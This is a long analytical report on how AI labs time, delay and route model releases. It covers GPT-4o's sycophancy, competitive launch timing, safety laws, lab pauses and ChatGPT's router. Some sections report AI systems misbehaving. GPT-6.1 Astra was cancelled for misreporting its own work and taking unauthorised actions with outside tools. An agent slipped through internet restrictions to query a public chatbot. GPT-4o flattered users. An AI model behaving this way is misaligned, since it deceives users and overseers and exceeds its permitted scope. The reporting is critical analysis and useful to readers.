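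Haste is a weak explanation for most of OpenAI's failure to catch GPT-4o's sycophancy before release. The A/B test measured whether users liked the answers, which was also what the new reward signal had trained the model to achieve. The test therefore missed the same problem as the training, and another month of testing would probably have produced more good results. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, a criticism that also applies to what the test measured.

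Haste better explains the final decision. The employees' doubts gave OpenAI a reason to stop and investigate, and a few days of wider use revealed the problem. OpenAI promised remedies including a test for sycophancy, an extra trial phase with volunteers for some updates, and a rule that concerns about behaviour can block a launch even when the metrics are good. The extra trial phase makes sense only if more time would sometimes help to find problems.

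OpenAI does not mention a rival or a deadline in its account, though a company will more readily admit to a flawed test than to a rushed one. Commercial pressure may have less directly influenced what OpenAI chose to measure, because a company that needs people to keep coming back has an obvious reason to train and test its product on whether they like it. But OpenAI also wants to know when answers are bad, and a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

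### Releases timed to rivals

The strongest public evidence that pressure from a competitor changed a lab's release date concerns GPT-5.2. In November 2025, Google launched Gemini 3, which topped industry leaderboards. On 1 December, Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI and postponed work on advertising and AI agents to concentrate on improving ChatGPT. In his memo, he promised to release a model the following week that would beat Gemini 3 (Goldman, 2025). According to The Verge's sources, OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.2 later in December but moved the launch forward to the 9th (Sun, 2025). OpenAI released the model on 11 December.

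That was 29 days after GPT-5.1, which came 97 days after GPT-5, according to the dates in Hall's *Next ChatGPT upgrade imminent following ‘code red’ declaration*.

OpenAI denied that the code red had set the release date. Fidji Simo, who ran its applications business, said it had helped with the release but was "not the reason it is coming out this week in particular". The company had worked on the model for many months, and selected customers had been testing it for several weeks. Kahn (2025) pointed out in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* that the model must therefore have been complete before Altman sent his memo.

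The two accounts conflict only about the last few weeks. Nobody claims that OpenAI built GPT-5.2 in ten days, and if the original date was later in December, launching early gained the company less than three weeks. Those weeks could still have mattered. According to *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo*, some employees asked for a delay, but they wanted time to improve the model, which doesn't show that safety tests were unfinished. The customers' trials don't show whether those tests were finished either. Companies such as the legal software firm Harvey and the note-taking service Notion were testing whether the model was useful, and had no particular reason to check whether it could help someone make a weapon. Simo said that OpenAI releases models only when it is confident that staff have followed the safety procedures.

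So there is fairly good evidence that competition changed the date, and very little about whether it changed the testing.

The evidence of rushing is weaker for the launches of September 2026. Mint reported that Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on the 1st and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the 3rd. Two days is far too short to build or properly test a frontier model, so at most either company could have responded by choosing the launch day for a model that was nearly ready. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also paused parts of its work on Astra in August because of concerns about hacking, which doesn't fit well with a simple rush to match Anthropic.

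Close dates are also common because labs release models so often. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often from the results of eight leading labs on 20 benchmarks. For each lab and benchmark, it calculates the average number of months between the dates on which the lab beat its own previous best score. The median of a lab's averages across benchmarks was 2.6 months for OpenAI, 2.9 for Anthropic, 3.0 for xAI, 3.6 for Google and 4.8 for Meta.

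On each benchmark, the measure counts only new models that set a record, so labs may release models more often than these figures suggest. OpenAI's mean gap of 4.4 months is much longer than its median because its gaps varied widely between benchmarks.

If a lab has four rivals that each launch a model on a random day once every three months, there is about a 50% chance that at least one of them launches within a week of any given date, and about a 20% chance that one launches within two days. Coincidences like the one in September 2026 should therefore happen regularly even if no lab pays attention to the others.

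Release dates can also fall close together for reasons other than competition. According to the chronology in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026), Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5 on 30 June 2026 and restored access to Fable 5 the next day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July. The US government had decided when Fable 5 could return, and had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to selected partners at first. OpenAI's planned dates also often shift because of development problems, a shortage of servers or rivals' announcements, according to the article by The Verge reproduced in TechYes' *Openai gpt 5 2 release date code red google response*.

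A short interval between releases doesn't prove that each model was tested briefly, because a lab can test one model while it trains the next. A company could release a model every three months and test each for six, but every model it sold would then be at least six months old. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from models newer than that, so a lab that waited this long while its rivals didn't would give up a lot of revenue. This is the problem the race model describes, and it is a better reason to suspect pressure on testing than a short gap between releases.

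### Late and missing system cards

Releasing a model before its safety report is a more direct sign of hurry. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card, Google's name for a system card, about three weeks later. Google called the first version experimental and said it had already tested the model, but people using it in those weeks had no published safety report to check that claim against.

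OpenAI released GPT-4.1 the following month without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. This argument is reasonable if more capable models that have already been tested can do everything the new model can, but it also lets the developer decide which of its own products need a public report. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 in July 2025 and didn't publish a system card until August, although it had presented Grok 4 as one of the most capable models in the world.

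A lab that releases a model without a card reporting its safety tests may still have run them. Staff may not have written up the results, or lawyers may have held the card back, but people outside the company can't easily tell whether the tests happened. Even a card published on time may give little detail. For GPT-5's most powerful setting, which spends extra compute on each answer, OpenAI reused the safety results from the ordinary reasoning model because it considered them close enough. It disclosed this, so readers could disagree with the decision.

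### What the law requires at release

When the Financial Times published its report, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo complained that no law required companies to tell the public what their models could do. This was true in the United States, where developers had made only voluntary commitments.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a transparency report before or when they release a new frontier model, which the law defines by the amount of compute used in training. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risks and disclose how far outside evaluators took part. A model card published three weeks after release, as Gemini 2.5 Pro's was, could now break the law if the model were trained with enough compute.

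The first dispute about this duty came within months. Musk's AI company, now called SpaceXAI, released Grok 4.5 in July 2026. According to the Center for AI Safety, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, argued that the company may have violated SB 53 by not publishing a transparency report with the model. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Anthropic would earn that in about eight minutes at its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, so the fine alone is unlikely to delay a launch. A company might worry more about a lawsuit by the attorney general, which would bring publicity and disclosure of documents.

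New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely follows California's law, but it gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California allows 15 days for most incidents. In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require annual audits of AI developers by independent third parties. An annual audit can reveal that a developer regularly skips tests, but it may come months after a release.

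Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including with simulated attacks, and to reduce the risks they find. The European Commission has been able to fine these developers since August 2026. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, under which they send the EU's AI Office a detailed safety report before release. They don't have to publish the full report, so regulators may learn more about a model than its users do.

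The code also calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators, including enough time, but doesn't define "appropriate". Charnock and colleagues propose basing access on how much more capable the new model is. For a minor update, evaluators could just send requests and read the answers. For a sharp rise in capability, they would see some of the model's internal workings and get substantial information about how the developer had built and tested it. They would get full access for the biggest advances. California's law has no comparable scale and sets no minimum period for testing, so a developer can give evaluators only four days and still comply, as long as it publishes its report on time.

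## Delayed and cancelled releases, and how safety researchers judge them

Because no law sets a minimum period for testing, developers mostly decide for themselves when a model is too dangerous to release. A safety framework should settle that question before a launch date or a rival's success puts pressure on the developer to release. But OpenAI and Anthropic have both made some of their rules depend on what competitors do.

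### Safety rules that depend on rivals

OpenAI's framework covers abilities that could lead to severe harm, which the company defines as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A model with "High" capability could make such harm easier to cause in existing ways, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before releasing it. A model with "Critical" capability could create new ways to cause such harm, so it needs safeguards during development as well.

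In April 2025 OpenAI added an exception. If another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements", it wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI explains in the full policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), that a rival's careless release could raise the risk to everyone and limit how much OpenAI's own precautions achieve. For example, if people can already get help with a weapon from another company's chatbot, a refusal by ChatGPT prevents less harm.

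OpenAI can use the exception only if it has rigorously confirmed what the rival did, publicly announces the change and judges that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause soon after OpenAI published it. The conditions stop OpenAI from lowering its safeguards to a competitor's level, but its minimum still depends on the least careful developer. If several companies adopted the same rule, each could lower its safeguards to just above that developer's and honestly say that its own change added little to the total risk.

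Anthropic began with a stricter rule. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed it to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The policy appears to have influenced at least one launch. In February 2025, Anthropic's safety staff warned Dario Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then nearly ready for release, might help people make biological weapons. Rivals were hurrying out their own models and Amodei was closing a multibillion-dollar funding round, but he told the team to take the time it needed, a decision he called "painful". After almost a week of tests, the team concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared. Anthropic released it slightly late, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025),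 which summarises reporting by Bloomberg.

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped the unilateral commitment. In the new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it argued that if one developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer could no longer do safety research on the strongest models. According to Semafor, one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

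Two of Anthropic's other reasons have less to do with rivals. First, Anthropic (2026) explained that its thresholds had proved hard to apply. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that they were safe, but the laboratory trials needed to prove that they were dangerous took so long that stronger models were available by the time the trials ended. Second, no single company could provide some of the protections Anthropic might later need. The research organisation RAND, for example, has described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

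In its February policy, Anthropic still promised to delay if it had a clear lead over every rival, or if all its close rivals had strong protections and it needed time to match them. Neither condition covers a close race against a rival without strong protections, although Armstrong and colleagues' model suggests that close races are the most dangerous.

This is some of the clearest evidence that competition has weakened a lab's safety rules, because Anthropic itself gave competition as a reason. It doesn't show that Anthropic released anything it would otherwise have held back. The company wrote at the time that it had not yet faced the situation it feared, in which it would have to stop while less careful rivals continued.

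### When the labs held back

Both companies did hold back later in 2026, while competitors were releasing new models.

| When | What the company held back | What a rival was doing |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI paused some training for two weeks | Anthropic was about to release Fable 5.1 |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models | Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 |
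| 28 September | OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra | Anthropic was ahead with Opus 5.5 |
| Announced 30 November | Anthropic delayed training its next model and paused general releases of frontier models | Google had just released several Gemini 4 models |

Kahn reported that the August pause was a response to the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI also tightened its security when early results showed how good GPT-6 Astra was at hacking. It later rated Astra's cybersecurity risk as critical, the first time it had given a model that rating. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI has to halt development at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards, so the pause was close to what its own rules required. The pause was short, and OpenAI still released Astra only two days after its rival's Fable 5.1.

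OpenAI's next pause seems to have put it at a greater commercial disadvantage. The company stopped work on its strongest models for about eleven days after an AI agent slipped through a gap in its internet restrictions and sent a query to a public chatbot, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. A more destructive agent might have used the same gap. Two days into the pause, Anthropic released Opus 5.5, which Mowshowitz thought gave it a clear edge at the high end. Stopping at that moment suggests that OpenAI cared about more than keeping up with competitors.

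OpenAI had legal reasons to be careful by then. In late September, Florida's attorney general asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT until third parties had approved its safeguards. Fear of the courts and concern for safety would both lead a company to pause soon after an incident, so the timing doesn't show which motivated OpenAI. But the timing is evidence against the idea that only competitors influence what a lab does.

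OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which wasn't covered by that pause, after its own researchers raised concerns. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that the model had done worse than GPT-6 Astra in two areas. It was more deceptive, and wasn't always truthful with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

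Jain described a trade-off between "staying within scope" and "avoiding laziness", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. A lazy model gives up or asks for help when it meets an obstacle, while a persistent one gets more done but may do things the user never authorised. OpenAI rejected GPT-6.1 Astra even though it was less lazy than earlier models, an improvement that matters to customers.

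Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra was probably less of a loss to OpenAI than it sounds. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, so customers already had a recent model. OpenAI also hoped to reuse the underlying model for further training, which would save much of what it had spent. By early December it had released GPT-6.2 Astra. Altman treated the decision as normal business and said that GPT-6.1 Astra would not have been good for users. He has a point, since few businesses want an agent that misreports its own work. The cancellation is therefore weak evidence of whether OpenAI would withhold a dangerous model that its customers liked. It does show that the company can act on employees' doubts, which it had failed to do before the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter users.

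### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's CEO, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI developers need to slow down enough to get through a dangerous period safely. He said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would use the time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as people intend. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

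Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests, weren't good enough for more capable models. It limited its employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing, according to Johnson's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a personal blog post, gives the most sceptical account of the delay. It notes that outsiders can't check how long the delay is, because they never saw the original date for pretraining and won't see it start. Anthropic also decides when the safety work is good enough to continue. Meanwhile, the company released Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay calling for a slower pace, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

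The same blog notes that Anthropic had already told investors about the delay in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, which said it lasted "more than a month" and was meant to improve protection against theft. This makes the delay more credible, because a company that lies in a prospectus risks legal penalties. The filing date also means that Anthropic didn't invent the delay after its flotation to improve its image, although it did choose to publicise it then.

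After the announcement, Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, and closed up 15.9%, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. This doesn't prove that investors reward caution, because the index company MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes that day, which forced funds that track those indexes to buy the shares.

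Anthropic may not lose much business for some time, because its newest models were three weeks old when it announced the pause. They would still be fairly recent after a month or two, but a pause lasting until the summer would do much more harm because the company depends so heavily on recent models. Anthropic appears to have given up more by holding back Mythos from February to June 2026. Amodei later wrote that this had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

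Safety explains the November decision better than scarce compute does, with some benefit to Anthropic's reputation. Scarce compute could explain part of the decision, because chips that aren't training a new model can serve customers. But Amodei said the company had moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. A company that was only short of chips would have no reason to reassign those employees.

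Competitors kept releasing models. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic had also done little with an earlier chance to reciprocate OpenAI's restraint. After OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, Mowshowitz suggested that Anthropic hold back new top models until the end of the year unless somebody caught up, but Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 six weeks later.

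### How safety researchers judge the pace

Many safety researchers welcome these delays but think they are much too small. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimates that delaying pretraining by six weeks puts off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026) says in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that this is probably a slight underestimate. The figure is so low largely because Anthropic's staff can keep improving methods and running experiments during the delay, then apply what they learn when pretraining starts.

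Lifland is more positive about another of Anthropic's measures. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use it for research into making future models more capable. Anthropic calls this an experiment and exempts safety work. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better successors. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept to the wait throughout the period when AI is speeding up its own development, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later and the automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later.

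Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates the resulting delays at about two months for AI research and three and a half to five months for white-collar work. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model for their estimates, so their agreement with Lifland isn't independent support. All these figures depend on uncertain assumptions about how quickly AI can improve itself.

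Even so, the estimates point to a problem in Amodei's own argument. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, but by these estimates his proposed waiting period would add a few months.

The underlying disagreement is about how much time safety research needs. Lifland and his colleagues believe it will take many years to learn how to make superintelligent AI safe. They would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Quickly, There's No Time*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano also wants a pause and thinks AI systems could take control within six to twelve months. Amodei replies that a full stop is neither feasible nor desirable,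 because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, its benefits are large, and he believes developers can build it safely. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz complains that Amodei never explains why he holds that last belief, or how Anthropic would find out if it were wrong.

Some of the harshest criticism has come from former employees. Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade" and that the leading companies weren't doing enough about it. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, left by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to. Its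 pauses that autumn support the claim that it slows down, though they followed failures of its controls.

On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). Resignations deprive a lab of skilled people and draw public attention to the risks, but they may also remove the employees most likely to object to a bad release. Researchers inside OpenAI raised the concerns that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra, and nobody outside the company could have done so before launch. Whether staff can do more good by leaving therefore depends on how often their managers listen to them, and the few public cases offer support for both leaving and staying.

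On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's stock market debut, the Center for AI Safety published a statement that Anthropic was "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web, it accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited the pause commitment Anthropic had dropped in February. Signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker, and Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks. They ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development, so the signatures don't show agreement about how fast AI should develop.

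Amodei's defence is what he calls a "race to the top". When candidates choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Anthropic can also point out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar safety frameworks within months of its first one. Amodei concedes that this approach works best for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. Critics accept much of his account but disagree about whether the influence on other companies justifies the added speed. Mowshowitz considers Anthropic's standards still "woefully inadequate", and so thinks that getting other companies to copy them isn't worth a faster race.

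Others think the alarm is overdone. Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, calls warnings of extinction "doomsday narratives", and the investor David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, has said they are "becoming a panic". Both men have financial interests in the industry, as do the lab leaders who call for caution.

### Models that stay inside the company

A lab that delays a release usually still has the model. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that some AI company staff consider their best models unsafe to release. If they are right, the public can't use the most dangerous models, and few outsiders can examine them.

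The argument for keeping such models internal is that releasing them gives everyone their abilities, including criminals. A developer can correct a filter after launch, but can't undo an attack the model has already helped with. Competitors also learn from released models, such as by training their own models on the answers. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese labs are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow them so closely. If American labs held models back for six more months, Chinese labs would lose about six months of new material to learn from.

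The opposing argument is that a model can do serious harm before anyone outside the lab has used it, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. A lab can also use an unreleased model to build the next one. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work. Withholding a model from customers doesn't slow this down, as ChinaTalk also points out, so the gap between what a lab has and what outsiders can study may keep growing. California's law does little to narrow that gap, because developers must publish a transparency report only when they release a model.

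Keeping a model internal protects against misuse by customers, but outside scrutiny helps guard against accidents and reckless use within the company. A lab can get some of both benefits by offering the model only to selected users or by giving outside evaluators access. Anthropic has given METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture what it calls "employee-like access" to its models. OpenAI has also agreed to give evaluators access. According to Mowshowitz, neither company has provided quite as much access as employees have, partly because both have trade secrets to protect.

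Under its February policy, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Each report must also cover any internal model that the company thinks poses significantly more risk than its public ones. At a minimum, this includes models that carry out large-scale research without human direction. OpenAI's 2025 framework also applies to powerful agents that only its employees use. Each company decides which of its internal models qualify, so outsiders may never learn about a model that the company has wrongly judged safe.

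Amodei now wants a law to take part of that decision away from companies. They would have to assess the risks each time they started training a frontier model or using one internally, and the government could block training, internal use or public release. Lifland supports this but expects disputes, because the science of risk assessment is too immature to settle hard cases.

### Why labs struggle to slow down together

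If all the leading labs paused together, none would fall behind the others. Pachocki wrote in September that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards. Amodei has called for companies to agree on limits to the rate of progress, though companies may not be allowed to coordinate in this way.

Competition law forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict what they sell, because customers then get less choice or pay more. An agreement to delay better models looks very similar, even if the motive is safety. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made such an agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Executives can favour the same policy without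 having made an agreement, so the subscribers will presumably need to show more than similar statements. Whatever its merits, the suit could discourage the companies from discussing pauses with each other.

Amodei had acknowledged a week earlier that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. He asked the US government for a narrow waiver that would let labs discuss safety, while Altman said safety work did not need to wait for one. Both can be right, because a lab can test its own models more thoroughly without anyone's permission, but promising a competitor to delay a launch is legally risky.

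The legal danger also affects how labs can signal restraint. When Mowshowitz proposed that Anthropic hold back its next models in response to OpenAI's cancellation, he advised it to do so without any announcement or commitment. But a silent pause does little to build trust, because rivals can't tell whether the lab is holding back deliberately or has nothing ready.

A law that applied to every developer would avoid much of this problem, because companies obeying it would not be making a private agreement. OpenAI told Florida that it was open to working with states on industry-wide policies. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a shared safety standards body, which they hope to set up by early 2027.

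Even a national law would not apply to Chinese developers, which is one of Amodei's main objections to stopping completely. ChinaTalk argues that the United States could slow down on its own and probably keep its lead, partly because China is short of chips. Lifland thinks that lead is far too short for the years of safety work he considers necessary, so he thinks an agreement with China is probably essential.

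## How developers choose which model answers a user

A developer can change what users get without delaying or withdrawing any model, by having a small model answer instead of a large one. This saves money, but it isn't necessarily bad for users, because a small model is faster and many questions don't need a large one.

### How a router works

A router chooses which model answers each request. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it said the router based its choice on the type of conversation, its complexity, whether the answer needed tools such as web search, and explicit instructions such as "think hard about this". Goldman noted that the system card listed a main model for ordinary questions, a reasoning model and a smaller version of each.

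The router chooses before either model has answered, so it can only estimate how likely the reasoning model is to give the better answer. Engineers can train it on past requests that both models answered, with a judgement of which answer was better. OpenAI said it also used signals from ChatGPT, including when users switched models and which answers they preferred.

The developer then sets a threshold and sends any request with an estimate above it to the reasoning model. A sensible threshold is the extra cost of a reasoning answer divided by what a better answer is worth to the developer. Suppose a fast answer costs 1 unit and a reasoning answer costs 10, so the extra cost is 9. If a better answer is worth 18 units, the developer should use the reasoning model when it has more than a 50% chance of doing better. If a better answer is worth 90 units, the threshold falls to 10%.

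For example, a router might receive 100 requests. The two models do equally well on 70 of them. The reasoning model has a 20% chance of giving a better answer on each of another 20, and a 60% chance on each of the last 10. If the router estimates these chances correctly, the threshold has the following effects.

| Threshold | Requests sent to the reasoning model | Expected number of better answers | Average cost per request |
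|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 6 | 1.9 |
| 10% | 30 | 10 | 3.7 |
| None (reasoning for everything) | 100 | 10 | 10 |

Lowering the threshold from 50% to 10% produces four more good answers, but each requires 45 extra units, compared with 15 for each of the first six. If a fast answer takes five seconds and a reasoning answer takes two minutes, the lower threshold also raises the average wait from about 17 seconds to 40.

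A developer may raise the threshold for using a reasoning model because of factors unrelated to the question. Scarce chips make reasoning answers more expensive, and a better answer may be worth less to the company if the user doesn't pay. Commercial pressure and scarce compute can therefore lower the quality of answers even if no model changes, and outsiders can't see the threshold.

Small changes in the share of reasoning answers have a large effect on cost. In this example, raising that share from 1% to 7% of requests increases the average cost by about 50%, from 1.09 units to 1.63. The gap between two real models can be wider than the example's ten to one. OpenAI charges 20 times as much in its API for text processed by GPT-6 Sol as by the smaller GPT-6 Luna, according to Business Today's *OpenAI expands GPT 6 lineup with Sol and Luna models*. If costs differed as much as those prices,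 the same shift would nearly double the average cost.

Real routers also misjudge requests, since a question's length doesn't reliably show how hard it is. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois who studies routing, told Goldman that "making it really work is very nontrivial". He suspected, but couldn't confirm, that GPT-5's router sometimes sent parts of one query to different models and combined answers that didn't quite agree. He still expects routing to last, partly because it lets a company keep using older models for questions they can answer well.

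### The rise and removal of the GPT-5 router

OpenAI's router broke on its first day. Altman wrote in a statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), that it was out of action for "a chunk of the day" and that GPT-5 "seemed way dumber" as a result. He said OpenAI would adjust the threshold, which he called the "decision boundary", so that people got the right model more often. He also promised to show more clearly which model had answered and to make it easier to turn on reasoning manually.

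The model menu came back within days, with the router as one option, called Auto, next to Fast and Thinking, according to Samaa TV.

The router brought reasoning models to many more people. Soon after the launch, Altman said the share of free users who used one had risen from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers from 7% to 24%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*. These are shares of users, so they don't show how much OpenAI's costs rose. Suppose the free users who used a reasoning model did so for one in five of their requests, and each sent as many requests as other free users. The share of free requests that went to a reasoning model would then have risen from about 0.2% to 1.4%, and the average cost in the example above would have risen by 11%, not 50%.

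On 11 December 2025, the day it released GPT-5.2, OpenAI removed the router for free users and for subscribers to Go, a plan that cost $5 a month. These users then got the fast GPT-5.2 Instant unless they selected Thinking themselves. OpenAI wrote in its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) that it made the change to "maximize choice".

Journalists reported other reasons. The Decoder wrote that, according to a source who spoke to WIRED, the router had reduced ChatGPT's daily users because a reasoning model can take minutes to answer. The article also cited the cost of sending more questions to expensive models. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* treated saving money as the main reason and suggested that OpenAI was counting on free users not to check which model they had. OpenAI told WIRED that, according to feedback, free and Go users preferred the standard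 chat experience.

User choice is the least convincing of these explanations. Free users could already select Thinking, so the change removed Auto without giving them a new option. The loss of daily users is more plausible because it fits both the source's account and OpenAI's statement about what people preferred. Altman had also declared a "code red" over ChatGPT ten days earlier. This was a commercial motive, but users who leave because answers take too long are also expressing a preference.

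Cost probably influenced the decision too. Plus and Pro subscribers kept the router, as one would expect if OpenAI were saving compute on users who don't pay. But subscribers may also be more willing to wait for a good answer, so we can't tell from this how much cost mattered.

The effect on free users was probably large, whatever the motive. Before the router, they had to choose a reasoning model themselves, and fewer than 1% did. Someone who doesn't know that a slower reasoning model exists is unlikely to look for it in a menu, even for a question about a contract or a symptom.

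OpenAI has since moved further from automatic choice. In March 2026 it moved Auto behind a "Configure" button for paying users. In August it gave Plus and Pro subscribers a slider to set the model's effort level, and it made the small GPT-5.6 Luna the default for free and Go users, with a Think button for harder questions. OpenAI also promised free and Go users unlimited text chats, subject to safeguards against abuse. The Decoder described the result as more chats but a weaker model.

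Since October 2026, Plus and Pro subscribers have had GPT-6 Sol in ordinary chats, while free and Go users have had GPT-6 Luna. Much of the choice that the router once made now depends on the user's subscription. This helps free users who ask many easy questions but may hurt those who ask a single hard one.

### Switching people in distress

OpenAI has also used its router for safety. From September 2025 it sent sensitive parts of conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to reasoning models. These were slower and more expensive than the model they replaced, so saving money can't explain the decision.

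A few weeks later, on 3 October, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant and said it now handled such conversations as well as GPT-5 Thinking. The company began sending them to Instant, which answers faster and saves computation by skipping the long reasoning. The switch applied when a user had chosen Auto or any non-reasoning model, so a person who had picked GPT-4o could get an answer from GPT-5 Instant. ChatGPT would say which model was active if the user asked.

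OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives evidence that the update improved the default model. The company worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reported that the share of responses falling short of its standards had dropped by 65% to 80%. OpenAI set those standards and measured the results itself. It compared the update with the previous default model, which is more direct evidence for updating Instant than for moving these conversations away from reasoning models.

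OpenAI's notes show that in October it replaced its practice of switching distressed users to a reasoning model, although Gizmodo later described the removal of the router in December as the end of that practice. The December change therefore removed less protection than it seemed to, provided OpenAI was right that its Instant models now handled these conversations as well as the reasoning models did. OpenAI didn't say in its October announcement how many conversations it was switching, or how many it switched by mistake.

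### Fable 5's fallback to a weaker model

Anthropic has published much more about Fable 5's fallback than OpenAI did about its switching. The fallback has been in place since the model launched on 9 June 2026.

Fable 5's misuse classifiers check each request. At launch they covered hacking, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). If a classifier flagged a request in one of Anthropic's apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered it. The classifiers also check what the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user didn't write can cause a switch, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*.

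Users see a notice, and a label on the answer shows which model wrote it. The menu then stays on the weaker model for the rest of the conversation unless the user changes it back. Users can turn off automatic switching, in which case a flagged request pauses the conversation until they edit the request or choose another model.

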